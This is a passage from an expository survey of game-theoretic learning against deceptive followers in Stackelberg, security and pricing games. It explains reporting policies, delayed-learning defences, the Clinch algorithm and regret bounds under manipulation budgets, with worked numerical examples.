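Gan and colleagues also offer a simpler policy for a defender whose list of types would be infinite, or who has no list at all. The defender plays the usual best commitment against the reported type, but randomizes over the targets between which that type is indifferent. It induces an attack on target i with probability

exp(φ · u(i)) / Σⱼ exp(φ · u(j)),

where u(i) is the defender's payoff from an attack on i, the sum runs over the tied targets, and φ is a positive constant. This is the softmax function. When φ is near 0, every tied target is about equally likely, and when φ is very large, the defender almost always picks the target that suits it best. The name "quantal response policy" comes from a model of human players who choose better actions more often but not always.

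An honest attacker doesn't mind the randomness, because the tied targets are worth the same to it, but a liar does, because it was usually counting on one of them. In the guard game, the report (1, 1) leads to each target half the time whatever φ is, so type (3, 1) gets 1 from lying. That is less than the 3/2 it would get from a defender who ignores deception, but more than the 3/4 it gets from honesty, so it still lies and the efficiency stays at 2/3. To stop it, the defender would also have to reward honesty, and the defender cannot work out how large a reward is needed using a policy that treats each report in isolation.

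### Tests on random games

Gan and colleagues tried these policies in simulated security games, averaging at least 50 runs for each result. They used one parameter to shift the attackers' payoffs from purely random towards zero-sum. With randomly generated types, the best policy was only slightly more efficient than ignoring deception. The quantal response policy was about as good as the others, except when φ was 10.

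The results changed when the list always included the zero-sum type. The best policy was then far more efficient than ignoring deception, and it sometimes gave the defender nearly as much as honest attackers would have. The quantal response policies usually fell between the two. If no attacker can credibly pose as purely hostile, deception causes little loss for a reporting policy to reduce.

Gan and colleagues used finite lists in all their tests, because they did not know how to compute an attacker's best lie against the quantal response policy when the list is infinite. The policy was also meant for infinite lists, but there is no experimental evidence for it in that case.

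### Games of other kinds

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* applies reporting policies to games of any kind, with a leader who knows how likely each type is and wants the best average payoff. In its main example, a ranger patrols one of two areas, and a poacher is one of two equally likely types. The ranger would average 0.25 against honest poachers but gets 0 if it ignores deception. It also gets 0 from the best single mix, which lies can't affect because it doesn't depend on the poacher's report. The ranger gets 0.2475 by breaking one tie against itself, much as in the guard game.

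The loss from ignoring deception can be much larger than this. In another example, the leader earns 1 from one type of follower if that type is honest, and a tiny amount ε from the other. The first type gains by posing as the second, so a leader that trusts reports earns ε from both. A leader that always plays the action that suits the first type, whatever the report, gives up its payoff from the second type but averages 1/2 across the two.

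Finding the best policy is much harder outside security games. Gan and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any policy reaches a given efficiency, so a fast general method almost certainly doesn't exist. For the average payoff with n types, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best payoff (unless P = NP), even if the follower has only three actions. A leader can secure 1/n of the best payoff by designing the policy around the single type that matters most.

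The best policy takes polynomial time to compute if the number of types is small and fixed. It also does for any number of types if the leader randomizes over outcomes and considers only policies under which every type does best by reporting honestly. The problem is then a linear program, because the leader no longer has to search through the combinations of lies that different types might tell. The problem remains hard if the leader randomizes but allows policies under which some types lie.

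In simulations of general games, a leader who ignored deception often did nearly as well as one facing honest followers, probably because some followers' lies happened to help the leader. The leader lost more to deception when there were more follower types, and the loss was clear when the list mixed followers with different degrees of hostility. The simulations also tested how much the policies depend on exact ties. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, the leader lost nothing by making the follower prefer each intended choice by 0.001, lost 2–3% with a margin of 0.01, and lost between a fifth and two fifths with a margin of 0.1.

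### Learning from incomplete attack data

Real defenders rarely get data as clean as a report. Park rangers, for instance, find only some of the snares that poachers set. In *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response*, Nguyen and Yadav (2022) study a defender who fits a model of the attacker's behaviour to such data. The model assumes that the attacker chooses each target with a probability proportional to exp(λ · U), where U is the attacker's expected payoff from that target. An attacker with λ = 0 picks targets at random, and one with a very high λ almost always picks the target with the highest expected payoff.

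A capable attacker can deceive the defender by acting as if its λ were lower. This makes its attacks less accurate but may draw the guards away from the targets the attacker values. Because the data are incomplete, the attacker knows only that the defender's estimate will be within some distance δ of the λ it imitates, and it plans for the worst estimate in that range.

The defender's policy now has to assign a mix of guards to every possible estimate. Nguyen and Yadav proved that two mixes are enough. The defender first finds the combination of a mix x* and a behaviour λ* that it prefers among those that give the attacker at least as much as it could secure by playing at its highest λ against the mix that hurts the attacker most. The defender then plays x* if the estimate is no higher than λ* + δ, and the mix that hurts the attacker most if it is higher. The attacker does best by imitating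 λ*, and the defender cannot improve on this policy even if it knows more about how its estimate relates to the attacker's behaviour.

An example has three targets and one guard, with λ between 0 and 3 and δ = 0.25.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, attack stopped | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Defender, attack succeeds | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Attacker, attack stopped | −3 | −2 | −3 |
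| Attacker, attack succeeds | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The best λ* is 0. As long as the estimate stays at or below 0.25, the defender always guards target 2, and the attacker gets an average of 1 by choosing targets at random. Above 0.25, the defender guards the three targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.20 and 0.46, and the attacker gets at most 0.33. Even a skilled attacker therefore chooses at random, and the defender gets 2/3 a round.

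Nguyen and Yadav tested the policy on random games, with 50 runs per result. Deception raised the attacker's payoff by 61% when the defender was unaware of it and the attacker knew exactly what the defender would learn. With δ at 0.25, the deceptive attacker's payoff was only 4% lower, so patchy data gave the defender little protection by itself. The two-mix policy recovered much of the defender's loss and took 13 seconds to compute with 100 targets. A wider range of possible λ helped the attacker against an unaware defender but hurt the attacker against this policy, so an attacker who faces the policy would gain by committing to a narrower range.

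These results hold for an attacker who sticks to a single-parameter model. An attacker who can vary its behaviour in other ways has more lies to choose from. Nguyen and Yadav leave richer models, such as neural networks, to future work.

### What a reporting policy takes for granted

A policy deters lies only if the attacker knows it and believes the defender will stick to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe isn't a leader. In its example, a leader gets a payoff of 3.5 by visibly committing to an even mix of two actions. One of the actions is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so a follower who can't see the commitment expects the leader to take that action, and the leader gets only 2.

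A policy is harder to believe when it relies on a threat. Suppose the defender in the three-target game correctly estimates λ at 3. It would get −0.30 a round by carrying out the threatened punishment, but 0.22 by guarding the targets with probabilities 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. An attacker who expects the defender to choose the higher payoff has no reason to fear the punishment. The policy in the guard game is easier to believe because the defender gives up only 0.01 a round by keeping to it. In both games, software that the defender cannot easily override would be more convincing than a promise.

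Most of these policies also rely on the attacker acting as the type it reported. A (3, 1) attacker who reports (1, 1) and then attacks A anyway gets 3/2, so the 0.50–0.49 mix does not deter it. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, address this by requiring that honesty give the attacker at least as much as any false report followed by any action. They show that a leader who knows the probability of each type can still compute its best randomized policy in polynomial time.

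Under this stricter condition, reports are useless in the guard game with two types. A (3, 1) attacker would make whichever report left A less protected, so the defender gains nothing by treating the reports differently. The defender's most efficient policy is to guard A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, whatever the attacker reports. It then gets 0.6 out of 0.75 from type (3, 1) and 0.4 out of 0.5 from type (1, 1), an efficiency of 0.8 in both cases. This is better than the 2/3 it would get by trusting reports, and it requires only the list of types, with no learning.

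The defender's list of possible attacker types may be wrong. If the defender has planned only for types (3, 1) and (1, 1), a (1, 3) attacker can claim to be type (1, 1) and attack B, which is guarded 49% of the time. The defender then gets 0.49 instead of the 0.75 it would have got against an honest attacker of this type, a ratio of 0.65. The adjustment that protected the defender from a different liar has left it exposed to this one. The attacker does not need a list of types, because the method of Birmpas and colleagues lets it claim any payoffs.

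In a security game, the defender knows to suspect the zero-sum report. But Chen and colleagues point out that in Stackelberg games in general, the best lie need not be a zero-sum type. The leader may therefore have to treat every report on the list as a possible lie.

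## Slowing the learner down so that deception does not pay

Most reporting policies require a list of the types the learner might face. Haghtalab and colleagues propose a defence that needs no such list, in which the learner waits a fixed number of rounds before acting on anything it observes. A follower who lies therefore loses payoff immediately but gains nothing until later. If the follower discounts the future and the wait is long enough, it benefits only from lies that lose it very little payoff.

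### How long to wait

Suppose the follower's payoff in each round is between 0 and 1, and its response in round t cannot affect the learner's actions before round t + D. At best, a lie in round t raises the follower's payoff from 0 to 1 in every round from t + D onwards. In round t, that gain is worth

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ/(1 − γ).

A follower who gave up more than ε = γᴰ/(1 − γ) in any round would do better to play its best response in that round, so a rational follower never gives up more than ε.

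If γ is 0.9 and the learner can tolerate an ε of 0.01, then γᴰ must be at most 0.001, which requires a delay of at least 66 rounds. If the learner reacts in the next round, D = 1 and the bound is 9, which rules out no lies because the follower can't give up more than 1 by lying. Haghtalab and colleagues use the simpler formula D = h · ln(h/ε), where h = 1/(1 − γ) is the follower's *horizon*, roughly the number of rounds ahead that matter to it. The formula gives 70 rounds here, slightly more than necessary.

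In the guard game, an attacker could give up 0.6 in a single test to gain 0.75 in every later round. With γ at 0.9, this gain is worth 6.75 if it starts in the next round, but less than the 0.6 the attacker gave up if it starts 24 rounds later.

Delay does not prevent lies that lose the attacker very little. If the guard is at A with probability p, the attacker loses |3 − 4p| by choosing the wrong target, which is almost nothing when p is close to 3/4. Payoffs in this game go up to 3, so a delay of 66 rounds still allows the attacker to give up as much as 0.03. A lie stays within that limit only when p is within 0.0075 of 3/4. The defender's estimate of the best mix might be wrong by about 0.0075, whereas the attacker who posed as type (1, 1) moved it by 0.25.

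The same reasoning applies to followers who send reports and also choose actions. *Learning to Lead* (2025) uses a delay to make such a follower choose both its report and its action almost entirely for immediate payoff.

### A buyer who feigns a low valuation

Much of the early work on impatient deceivers was about pricing. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studied exchanges that sell advertising space on web pages. Many of these auctions have only one bidder, so the seller in effect names a price and the buyer accepts or rejects it. The same buyer may return thousands of times a day.

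Suppose the buyer values each advertisement at 0.50. If the buyer is honest, a seller using a standard algorithm with no external regret will learn to charge about 0.50. But if the buyer rejects every price above 0.01, the seller will learn to charge 0.01. The seller's external regret is still close to zero, because no other fixed price would have earned more from those responses. The better the algorithm is at reducing external regret, the faster the price falls. Amin and colleagues therefore measured the seller's loss by its Stackelberg regret, which they called "strategic regret".

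Their simplest algorithm starts with a price of 1, multiplies it by a constant slightly below 1 after each rejection, and never raises it. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the recommended constant lowers the price by about 1% each time. A buyer that rejects a profitable price loses that round's surplus but gets about 1% off all later prices. A buyer with a value of 0.50 and a γ of 0.9 holds out until the price is about 0.46. The seller then earns about 4,520 in total, compared with 5,000 from charging a truthful buyer 0.50 throughout. Smaller price cuts would give the buyer less reason to hold out, but the seller would take longer to reach an acceptable price. The seller's regret grows at most in proportion to h√T, where T is the number of rounds, and the seller does not need to know γ.

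*Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) proved that no algorithm in a broad family that includes this one can have regret that grows more slowly than √T. It also introduced an algorithm, outside this family, that deters the buyer from rejecting prices below its value. The new algorithm's regret is within a factor of about log T of the theoretical minimum.

A learner can also make lies more expensive. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a scheme in which the seller first charges random prices between 0 and 1, then uses the responses to set later prices. A lie costs the buyer the difference between its value and the current price, so lies are cheap only when the two are close. In 1,000 rounds of random prices, the buyer gets only about 100 chances on average to lie for less than 0.05. A buyer with little to gain from later prices can therefore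 distort only a small part of the seller's data.

### Building delay into a learning algorithm

Haghtalab and colleagues turned these ideas into a general procedure:

1. Work out what errors the learner will see if the follower gives up at most ε in each round.
2. Choose a learning algorithm that still works when its data contain such errors.
3. Delay the algorithm's access to the follower's responses for long enough to keep the follower's sacrifices below ε.

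The errors differ between games. In pricing, a buyer who gives up at most ε behaves as if its value were slightly higher or lower. If the buyer's value varies from round to round and its distribution is smooth, this changes the average revenue from each price only slightly. In a security game, the attacker responds truthfully to most commitments but may choose the wrong target when a commitment leaves it nearly indifferent. That choice reduces the attacker's payoff very little but can reduce the defender's a lot, so the defender's algorithm has to avoid such commitments when it chooses a final mix.

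For the third step, Haghtalab and colleagues imagine an *information screen*, a third party that controls when the learner sees each response. A screen that hides more gives the follower less reason to lie but leaves the learner with less to learn from.

The simplest way to create a delay of D rounds is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in rotation. The first copy handles rounds 1, D + 1, 2D + 1 and so on, and sees only the responses from those rounds. This works with any algorithm, but each copy has to learn from scratch, so the total regret can be up to D times as large.

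A learner often does better working in *batches*, planning each batch of rounds in advance and looking at the responses only when the batch is over. It can then run one test per batch and use the remaining rounds to play the best strategy it has found so far.

To price for a buyer with a fixed value, for example, the seller keeps track of an interval that must contain this value, starting with 0 to 1. In each batch it does the following:

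1. Offer the midpoint of the interval once.
2. If the buyer accepts, discard the part of the interval below the midpoint, and if the buyer refuses, discard the part above it. In either case, keep a margin of one quarter of the interval's width on the discarded side, in case the buyer lied.
3. For the rest of the batch, charge a price just below the interval found in the previous batch (or 0 in the first batch).

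The buyer accepts the safe price in the third step, because its responses in those rounds don't affect later prices. Each test shrinks the interval by a quarter.

The seller can lose a whole sale on a test, but each batch has only one test. In the other rounds, the seller loses at most about the width of the interval. These losses shrink from batch to batch, so their total stays bounded however many tests the seller runs. Total regret is at most about log T for the tests plus h log h for the delays. If the seller offered each test price for the whole batch, its regret could be as large as the number of tests times the length of the delay. With γ at 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the seller needs 33 tests, and its regret is at most about 265 with safe prices and about 2,700 without them.

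Before the batch method, the best regret bound for a fixed-value buyer was about h log h · log log T, from a delayed search that Alexey Drutsa published in 2017. The batch method improves on this bound when the buyer's horizon is long compared with log T. For a very impatient buyer, Drutsa's method is still better because it uses fewer tests.

### Clinch: faster learning in security games

Delay slows every test, so it helps to need fewer of them. Earlier methods for security games mapped the attacker's response regions one by one, and even in the best of them the number of tests grew roughly as n³ for n targets. Haghtalab and colleagues introduced the algorithm Clinch, which needs only about n tests, ignoring logarithmic factors.

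Call a defender's commitment *conservative* if it puts no guards on targets that the attacker would not attack anyway. Exactly one conservative commitment is best for the defender, and it also gives the attacker the lowest possible payoff. Clinch uses this property to search for the commitment that minimizes the attacker's payoff, without mapping any regions.

Each attack reveals a minimum for how often the best commitment guards the attacked target. Suppose the attacker hits target A when the guard is there 40% of the time. A must be the attacker's most profitable target given how the guard currently splits its time. The attacker can't earn more under the best commitment than it does now, so the best commitment must cover A at least 40% of the time. From then on, Clinch never tests less than 40% coverage of A.

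Haghtalab and colleagues give a simple version of the algorithm for a single guard. In each test, the defender divides its unlocked coverage equally among the targets, then locks in the current coverage of the target the attacker chooses. The table shows four tests with three targets, worth 3, 2 and 1 to an honest attacker.

| Test | Coverage of A, B, C | Target attacked | Locked in for A, B, C | Left to assign |
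|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | A | 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.22, 0.22 | B | 0.33, 0.22, 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.48, 0.37, 0.15 | A | 0.48, 0.22, 0 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10 | B | 0.48, 0.32, 0 | 0.20 |

The locked-in coverage approaches the best commitment, which is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. Each test multiplies the unassigned coverage by 1 − 1/n, so reaching a given accuracy takes a number of tests proportional to n. In this example, 0.0003 is left unassigned after 20 tests.

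The full version handles more complicated restrictions on where guards can go. It tests the centre of the set of commitments still possible, and each attack removes a fixed fraction of the set or settles the coverage of at least one target. It then uses binary searches to remove coverage from targets that don't need it.

If the attacker's lie lowers its payoff by at most ε, the clue is still almost right. The defender allows for the error by locking in slightly less coverage, reduced by ε times a constant that reflects how strongly coverage affects the attacker's payoff. Once the search is over, the defender takes a little coverage away from the target it wants the attacker to choose, so that choosing any other target would lower the attacker's payoff by more than ε.

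No algorithm can do much better than Clinch, because describing the best commitment takes an amount of information roughly proportional to n, while each attack reveals only which of the n targets the attacker chose.

Haghtalab and colleagues compared Clinch with the best earlier algorithm, SecuritySearch, in simulations with honest attackers. With 5 targets worth about the same, Clinch needed fewer than 100 tests and SecuritySearch needed more than 10,000. With 100 such targets, Clinch needed fewer than 2,000 and SecuritySearch needed more than 100 million. When payoffs were random, Clinch needed about as many tests as before, while SecuritySearch needed over 4,000 for 5 targets and over 2 million for 100.

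### How much regret remains

The next table gives the upper bounds that Haghtalab and colleagues proved on total regret over T rounds for several kinds of game. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Game | Effect of cheap lies | Total regret is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Security game | Wrong target when nearly indifferent | n(log T + h) |
| Pricing, fixed value | Value seems slightly different | log T + h log h |
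| Pricing, varying value | Value seems slightly different | √T + h |
| Strategic classification | Features shift slightly | h^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4) |
| Any finite game | Wrong action when nearly indifferent | h(√m/V + m^2.5 · n) |

As before, h is the follower's horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The number of targets in security games, or of follower actions in finite games, is n. The other symbols are explained below.

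In security games, regret grows only logarithmically with the length of play if h is fixed, so the defender's average loss per round shrinks quickly.

If the buyer's value varies, the seller can't rely on binary search, because it learns little about the distribution of values from a single refusal. Instead it rotates through a set of prices and drops those that are clearly worse than another. With delay, the seller keeps offering a bad price for a while after it has enough evidence to drop it. It also offers the other remaining prices during this time, so the bad price takes up only a share of the extra rounds. The loss from the delay is therefore added to the usual √T. Amin and colleagues had earlier achieved a loss of about √T + h² in a version of this problem with a fixed set of possible prices.

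In strategic classification, a learner publishes a rule for classifying people or messages by d numerical features, and those who expect an unfavourable result can change their features at a cost. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that this cost rises steeply enough for a follower who gives up at most ε to end up close to its honest choice. The learner gradually adjusts its rule using the losses it observes, and creates the delay by running D copies in rotation. With honest followers, regret over T rounds is about √d · T^(3/4). Each copy plays only T/D rounds, so the total for all of them is

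D · √d · (T/D)^(3/4) = D^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4),

where D is roughly proportional to h. The cost of patience is therefore small, but learning is slow even without it. To halve the average regret per round, the learner needs 16 times as many rounds.

The bound for finite games is the weakest. Here m is the number of actions available to the learner, and V is the probability that a random commitment falls well inside the region containing the best commitment. The algorithm tries random commitments until one falls well inside this region, then searches the region for the best commitment. If the learner has many actions, V can be so small that the bound is of no practical use. This version of the theorem comes from Haghtalab and colleagues' journal article. It improves on their 2022 bound, which contained a term in h², and no longer requires the learner to know γ.

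### When the learner does not know the discount factor

A learner that doesn't know how patient the follower is can't calculate the necessary delay. If the delay is too short, the follower can profit from larger lies, and if it is too long, the learner learns more slowly than necessary.

For security games, Haghtalab and colleagues solve this problem by running several copies of Clinch, each with twice the delay of the one before. The first copy uses rounds 1, 3, 5 and so on, the second uses rounds 2, 6, 10 and so on, and the third uses rounds 4, 12, 20 and so on. If the attacker is patient enough to require a delay of 66 rounds, the first six copies may be misled, but the seventh, which has a delay of 128, and all slower copies are safe.

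The defender doesn't know which copies are safe, but it can compare their results. Each copy keeps a range of possible values for the best coverage of each target. The safe copies' ranges all contain the true value, so they overlap. The defender starts with the slowest copy and adds faster ones as long as all the ranges overlap, then chooses a mix from the overlap. A misled copy can shift this choice, but only within the fastest safe copy's range.

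The method's regret is at most about n · log T · (log T + h). The term for the follower's patience is now multiplied by log T, and Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether this extra factor can be avoided.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested simplified versions of both methods against simulated attackers in games with 3 and 10 targets. Regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds when a single fixed batch size was too small for the attacker's patience, but always grew more slowly with several copies. They also tried *hyperbolic* discounting, in which a payoff τ rounds away is worth 1/(1 + kτ) as much as an immediate one. This falls more slowly than γᵗ in the long run, so the attacker still values distant rewards. Under this discounting, the best batch size depended heavily on the length of the game, and the method with several copies sometimes did better than every batch size they tried.

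The simulations left out the most dangerous attackers. In each round, the simulated attackers considered whether a lie would benefit them if they responded honestly from then on, so they could not plan a series of lies that would work only in combination. The theorems cover such plans, but only for followers with a constant discount factor.

### When the follower is nearly as patient as the learner

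The delay has to grow quickly as γ approaches 1. The table shows the shortest delay that keeps the follower's sacrifice per round at or below 0.01.

| γ | Horizon h | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,508 |

In a game of 10,000 rounds, the last of these delays would prevent the learner from ever using what it had observed. A better algorithm can't remove the problem, at least in pricing. Amin and colleagues proved that any algorithm the seller uses has worst-case regret that grows at least in proportion to the buyer's horizon, and *Learning in repeated auctions* gives a minimum of one twelfth of that horizon. Against a buyer who doesn't discount, worst-case regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

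These bounds also assume that the learner doesn't discount its own payoffs. If a learner with a γ of 0.9 waited 66 rounds, only about 0.1% of the game's total value to it would remain by the time it could act on its first observation. Whether waiting helps the learner therefore depends on how patient the follower is compared with the learner. The No Learning Theorem applies to a buyer who is exactly as patient as the seller, and *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) found that this is the only case in which the seller can't gain by changing its prices over time.

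Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers really are less patient than the exchanges that sell to them. Ads aimed at people who have just looked at a product soon lose their value, as do ads for films that have already opened. If γ reflects the chance that the follower will leave the game, γ = 0.9 means a 10% chance of leaving each round. A defender who expects to face the same smuggling ring for years can't count on the ring being impatient for either reason.

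## How much loss no learner can avoid

Delay works only against an opponent who is less patient than the learner. If the opponent is equally patient, the learner's losses depend on how much the opponent is able or willing to lie. Güçlü and colleagues worked out this relationship for one game. They give the follower a manipulation budget C, which limits the sum of its squared departures from its myopic best responses over T rounds. However the leader learns, its worst-case regret is at least of the order of

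max(log T, min(C, T)),

and a simple learning rule achieves this. The log T comes from noise in the leader's observations, so it remains even if the follower is honest. Once C exceeds log T, regret grows in proportion to the budget, until the leader is losing a fixed amount in every round.

### Why the follower exaggerates

In this game the leader chooses a number u and the follower chooses a number v. Both want u + v to be close to a target ζ, which is the follower's type and which only the follower knows. One can think of ζ as the amount of work a job needs, and of u and v as the two players' contributions. Their costs in each round are

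leader: (ζ − u − v)² + 2u² + βv²

follower: (ζ − u − v)² + v²,

where β is a positive constant that both players know. Both lose by missing the target. The follower also pays for its own work, and the leader pays for everyone's.

Suppose β is 3/2. A leader who knew ζ and could choose both numbers would pick u = 3ζ/13 and v = 4ζ/13, at a cost of 6ζ²/13. It cannot choose v, but it can get the same result by announcing how it will react to the follower:

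u = (ζ − v)/3.

The follower's best response to this rule is to contribute exactly 4ζ/13.

A leader who doesn't know ζ replaces it in the rule with an estimate, z. The follower's best response is then (6ζ − 2z)/13, at a cost to the follower of (3ζ − z)²/13. This cost is lowest when z = 3ζ, so the follower wants the leader to think the job is three times as big as it is. The leader would then do all the work, and its cost would be 2ζ², more than four times its cost when it knows ζ.

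The leader sees the follower's contribution with some random noise, and infers a bigger job from a bigger contribution. To exaggerate the job, the follower must therefore work harder than it would like. If it contributes m more than its best response, its loss in that round rises by 13m²/9. Halving m cuts this added loss to a quarter but only halves the effect on the leader's estimate. A follower that will benefit from small lies over many later rounds therefore gains much more from them than it loses.

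The leader loses when its estimates are wrong and when the follower's contributions depart from the ones the leader wanted. Güçlü and colleagues show that the leader's regret equals, up to constant factors, the sum of its squared estimation errors and the follower's squared departures.

### Why the leader can't correct for the exaggeration

A leader who knows that the follower exaggerates might try to discount what it sees. The lower bound shows that this can't solve the problem, because an accurate leader always gives some follower a reason to imitate another. The argument goes as follows for a game of 10,000 rounds with a budget of 100:

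1. Consider two followers, one with ζ = 1 and one with ζ = 1.1. The follower with ζ = 1 wants the leader to believe 3, so it would rather pass for 1.1 than be recognized.
2. Suppose the leader has very low regret against both. Its estimates must then be close to 1 for one follower and 1.1 for the other, and neither follower can be manipulating much.
3. The follower with ζ = 1 can copy the other by contributing about 0.046 more in each round. The leader then sees exactly what it would have seen from the other follower, and settles on an estimate of 1.1.
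4. This costs the follower about 31 over the whole game, which is within its budget, and saves it about 300.
5. The follower with ζ = 1 would therefore not have behaved as step 2 requires, so the leader can't have very low regret against both.

For other budgets below T, the proof uses two types separated by a distance proportional to √(C/T). By imitating the other type, the follower loses an amount proportional to C and gains an amount proportional to √(CT). The gain exceeds the loss when the types are close enough together. The leader can remove this incentive only by distinguishing the two types less well. But an error of about √(C/T) in each round adds up to a total squared error of about C, so the leader still loses about C.

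The bound holds even if the follower isn't perfectly rational. If C is proportional to T, the follower can fall short of its best possible result by a small fixed amount in every round. The bound also holds if the follower chooses whichever of its nearly optimal plans hurts the leader least.

The log T part needs a separate argument. After t honest but noisy observations, the leader's squared error is typically about 1/t, and these errors add up to about log T. Manipulation complicates this argument because a follower's lies depend on its type and so might reveal that type. Güçlü and colleagues prove that this extra information can't reduce the worst-case regret below the order of log T.

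The lower bound holds however the leader estimates from past observations, but it assumes the leader always puts the estimate into the same incentive rule. Güçlü and colleagues fixed the rule to isolate the effect of learning. Reporting policies limit deception by changing what the leader does with its information, so a leader who could also change the incentive rule might lose less. The argument also relies on every type losing almost nothing from a small lie, which is a feature of the quadratic costs. In the guard game, by contrast, an attacker can lie with little loss only when the two targets are worth almost the same to it.

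### A rule that achieves the minimum

The leader can achieve the best possible order of regret by averaging. With β at 3/2, its estimate in round t is

zₜ = (1/t) · Σ (13Yₛ + 2zₛ)/6,

where the sum runs over all earlier rounds s, and Yₛ is the contribution the leader saw in round s. If the result falls outside the range of possible types, the leader moves it to the nearest end of the range. The formula removes the effect of the leader's own estimate on the follower's behaviour, so each term equals ζ plus noise plus 13/6 of the follower's lie in that round. (Dividing by t rather than t − 1 pulls the first few estimates towards zero, but this effect soon fades.)

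Averaging also reduces the weight of each lie over time. A lie in round 10 makes up a tenth of the evidence at the time, but only a ten-thousandth by round 10,000. Güçlü and colleagues use this to show that the squared errors caused by lying add up to at most a constant times the follower's total squared departures. The leader doesn't need to know C. If the budget is larger than T, a rational follower won't use all of it, because it can't save more than an amount proportional to T.

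For a game of 10,000 rounds, the formula gives these orders of magnitude:

| Budget C | Total regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The constants that the formula omits can make a large difference. Ignoring noise, suppose a follower has ζ = 1 and the leader thinks types up to 3 are possible. With a budget of 100, the follower could contribute 0.083 too much in every round and convince the leader that ζ is 1.18. The leader would lose about 175 in total and the follower would be about 430 better off. With a budget of 10,000, the follower's best plan is to lie most at the start, because early observations affect every later average. The follower then uses only about 620 of the budget, and the leader loses about 1,800.

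Learning can still help the leader when regret grows in proportion to T, even though the leader never gets close to what it could have achieved by knowing the truth. Against the follower with the larger budget, a leader that learns loses about 0.18 a round. It would lose about 0.38 a round if it ignored the follower's behaviour and always assumed that ζ was 0.

### When manipulation helps the leader

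In Güçlü and colleagues' example of a follower whose lies help the leader, ζ is either 1 or −1, and the leader uses only the latest observation:

zₜ₊₁ = Yₜ + 2zₜ/13.

This rule leaves out the last step of the conversion, multiplying by 13/6, so the estimates average only 0.46 when ζ is 1 and the follower is honest. The follower wants to raise them to 3, and the true value of 1 lies between 0.46 and 3. The next table shows the long-run results when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3.

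| Budget per round | Average estimate when ζ = 1 | Leader's average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.1461 |
| 0.0003 | 0.476 | 0.1457 |
| 0.01 | 0.545 | 0.1546 |

The largest budget in the table produces the most accurate estimates but also the highest regret. To correct the leader's estimate that far, the follower has to contribute much more than the leader wants, and the leader loses more from this than it gains from the better estimate. In this example, the leader benefits from manipulation only if the budget is below about 0.0012 a round.

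The benefit also depends on β, which measures how much the leader dislikes the follower's work. A small manipulation budget helps the leader when β is 1 or 3/2, but even a small one hurts the leader when β is 2.

The improvement is only about 0.3%, and the leader could do far better by fixing its rule. Against an honest follower with ζ = 1, the averaging rule has a total regret of about 2 over 10,000 rounds, compared with about 1,461 for the biased rule. The example is mainly a warning that good test results against mild deception don't prove a learner is robust, since the deception may be cancelling out one of the learner's own mistakes.

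### Budgets in other learning problems

Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, found a similar pattern for bandit algorithms. In their model, a website recommends one of K restaurants to each visitor and learns from the ratings. Each restaurant wants as many recommendations as possible, and can raise its ratings by giving discounts until its budget runs out. If the restaurants' budgets total B, the website's regret over T visitors is at most of the order of max(B, K log T) under three standard algorithms (UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling).

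A simple case shows why the regret is close to the budget. Suppose the best restaurant has an average rating of 0.7, and a worse one has an average of 0.5 and 20 to spend on discounts. After n visits, the discounts have raised its average to 0.5 + 20/n, which stays above 0.7 until the 100th visit. Each of those 100 visitors loses 0.2 by not going to the best restaurant, so the total loss is 20. If the restaurant were only slightly worse, it would fool the website for longer, but each visitor would lose less.

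Feng and colleagues proved that if the website uses UCB, a restaurant always does best by spending its whole budget on its first visitor. They also showed that the website's regret can then match their upper bound, up to constants.

The result depends on who can manipulate the ratings. Feng and colleagues assume that nobody can lower the ratings of the best restaurant. Earlier research showed that without this restriction, an attacker with a budget of only about log T can make the regret of UCB and ε-greedy grow in proportion to T. A small budget is enough because once the attacker has made the best restaurant look bad, the website rarely recommends it, which leaves few ratings to lower.

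Feng and colleagues measure the budget by adding up the sizes of the changes to the ratings, and a restaurant has no reason to save any of it. Güçlü and colleagues add up squared departures instead, and their follower is also penalized for each lie, so it may stop well before the budget runs out. In both models, a learner with a suitable rule loses at most about as much as the deceivers spend, plus the ordinary loss from learning. A designer can use either result as a guarantee only with an independent reason to believe that the budget is small.

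### Followers without a budget

*Learning Against a Strategic Agent in Principal-Agent Games* (Velicheti, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies the game with contributions u and v, without the budget that Güçlü and colleagues later added. The leader uses an *explore-then-commit* strategy: it studies the follower for a while, then settles on an estimate and keeps it for the rest of the game. If the follower is myopic, the leader's regret grows only in proportion to √T, so the leader eventually overcomes its lack of information. If the follower is patient, it may prefer to make the leader's regret grow in proportion to T.

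Suppose the leader explores for 100 of 10,000 rounds, and a follower with ζ = 1 spends those rounds imitating a follower with ζ = 3. The imitation leaves the follower about 123 worse off during exploration but about 3,000 better off over the remaining 9,900 rounds. The leader, who now does all the work, loses about 15,000 over those 9,900 rounds.

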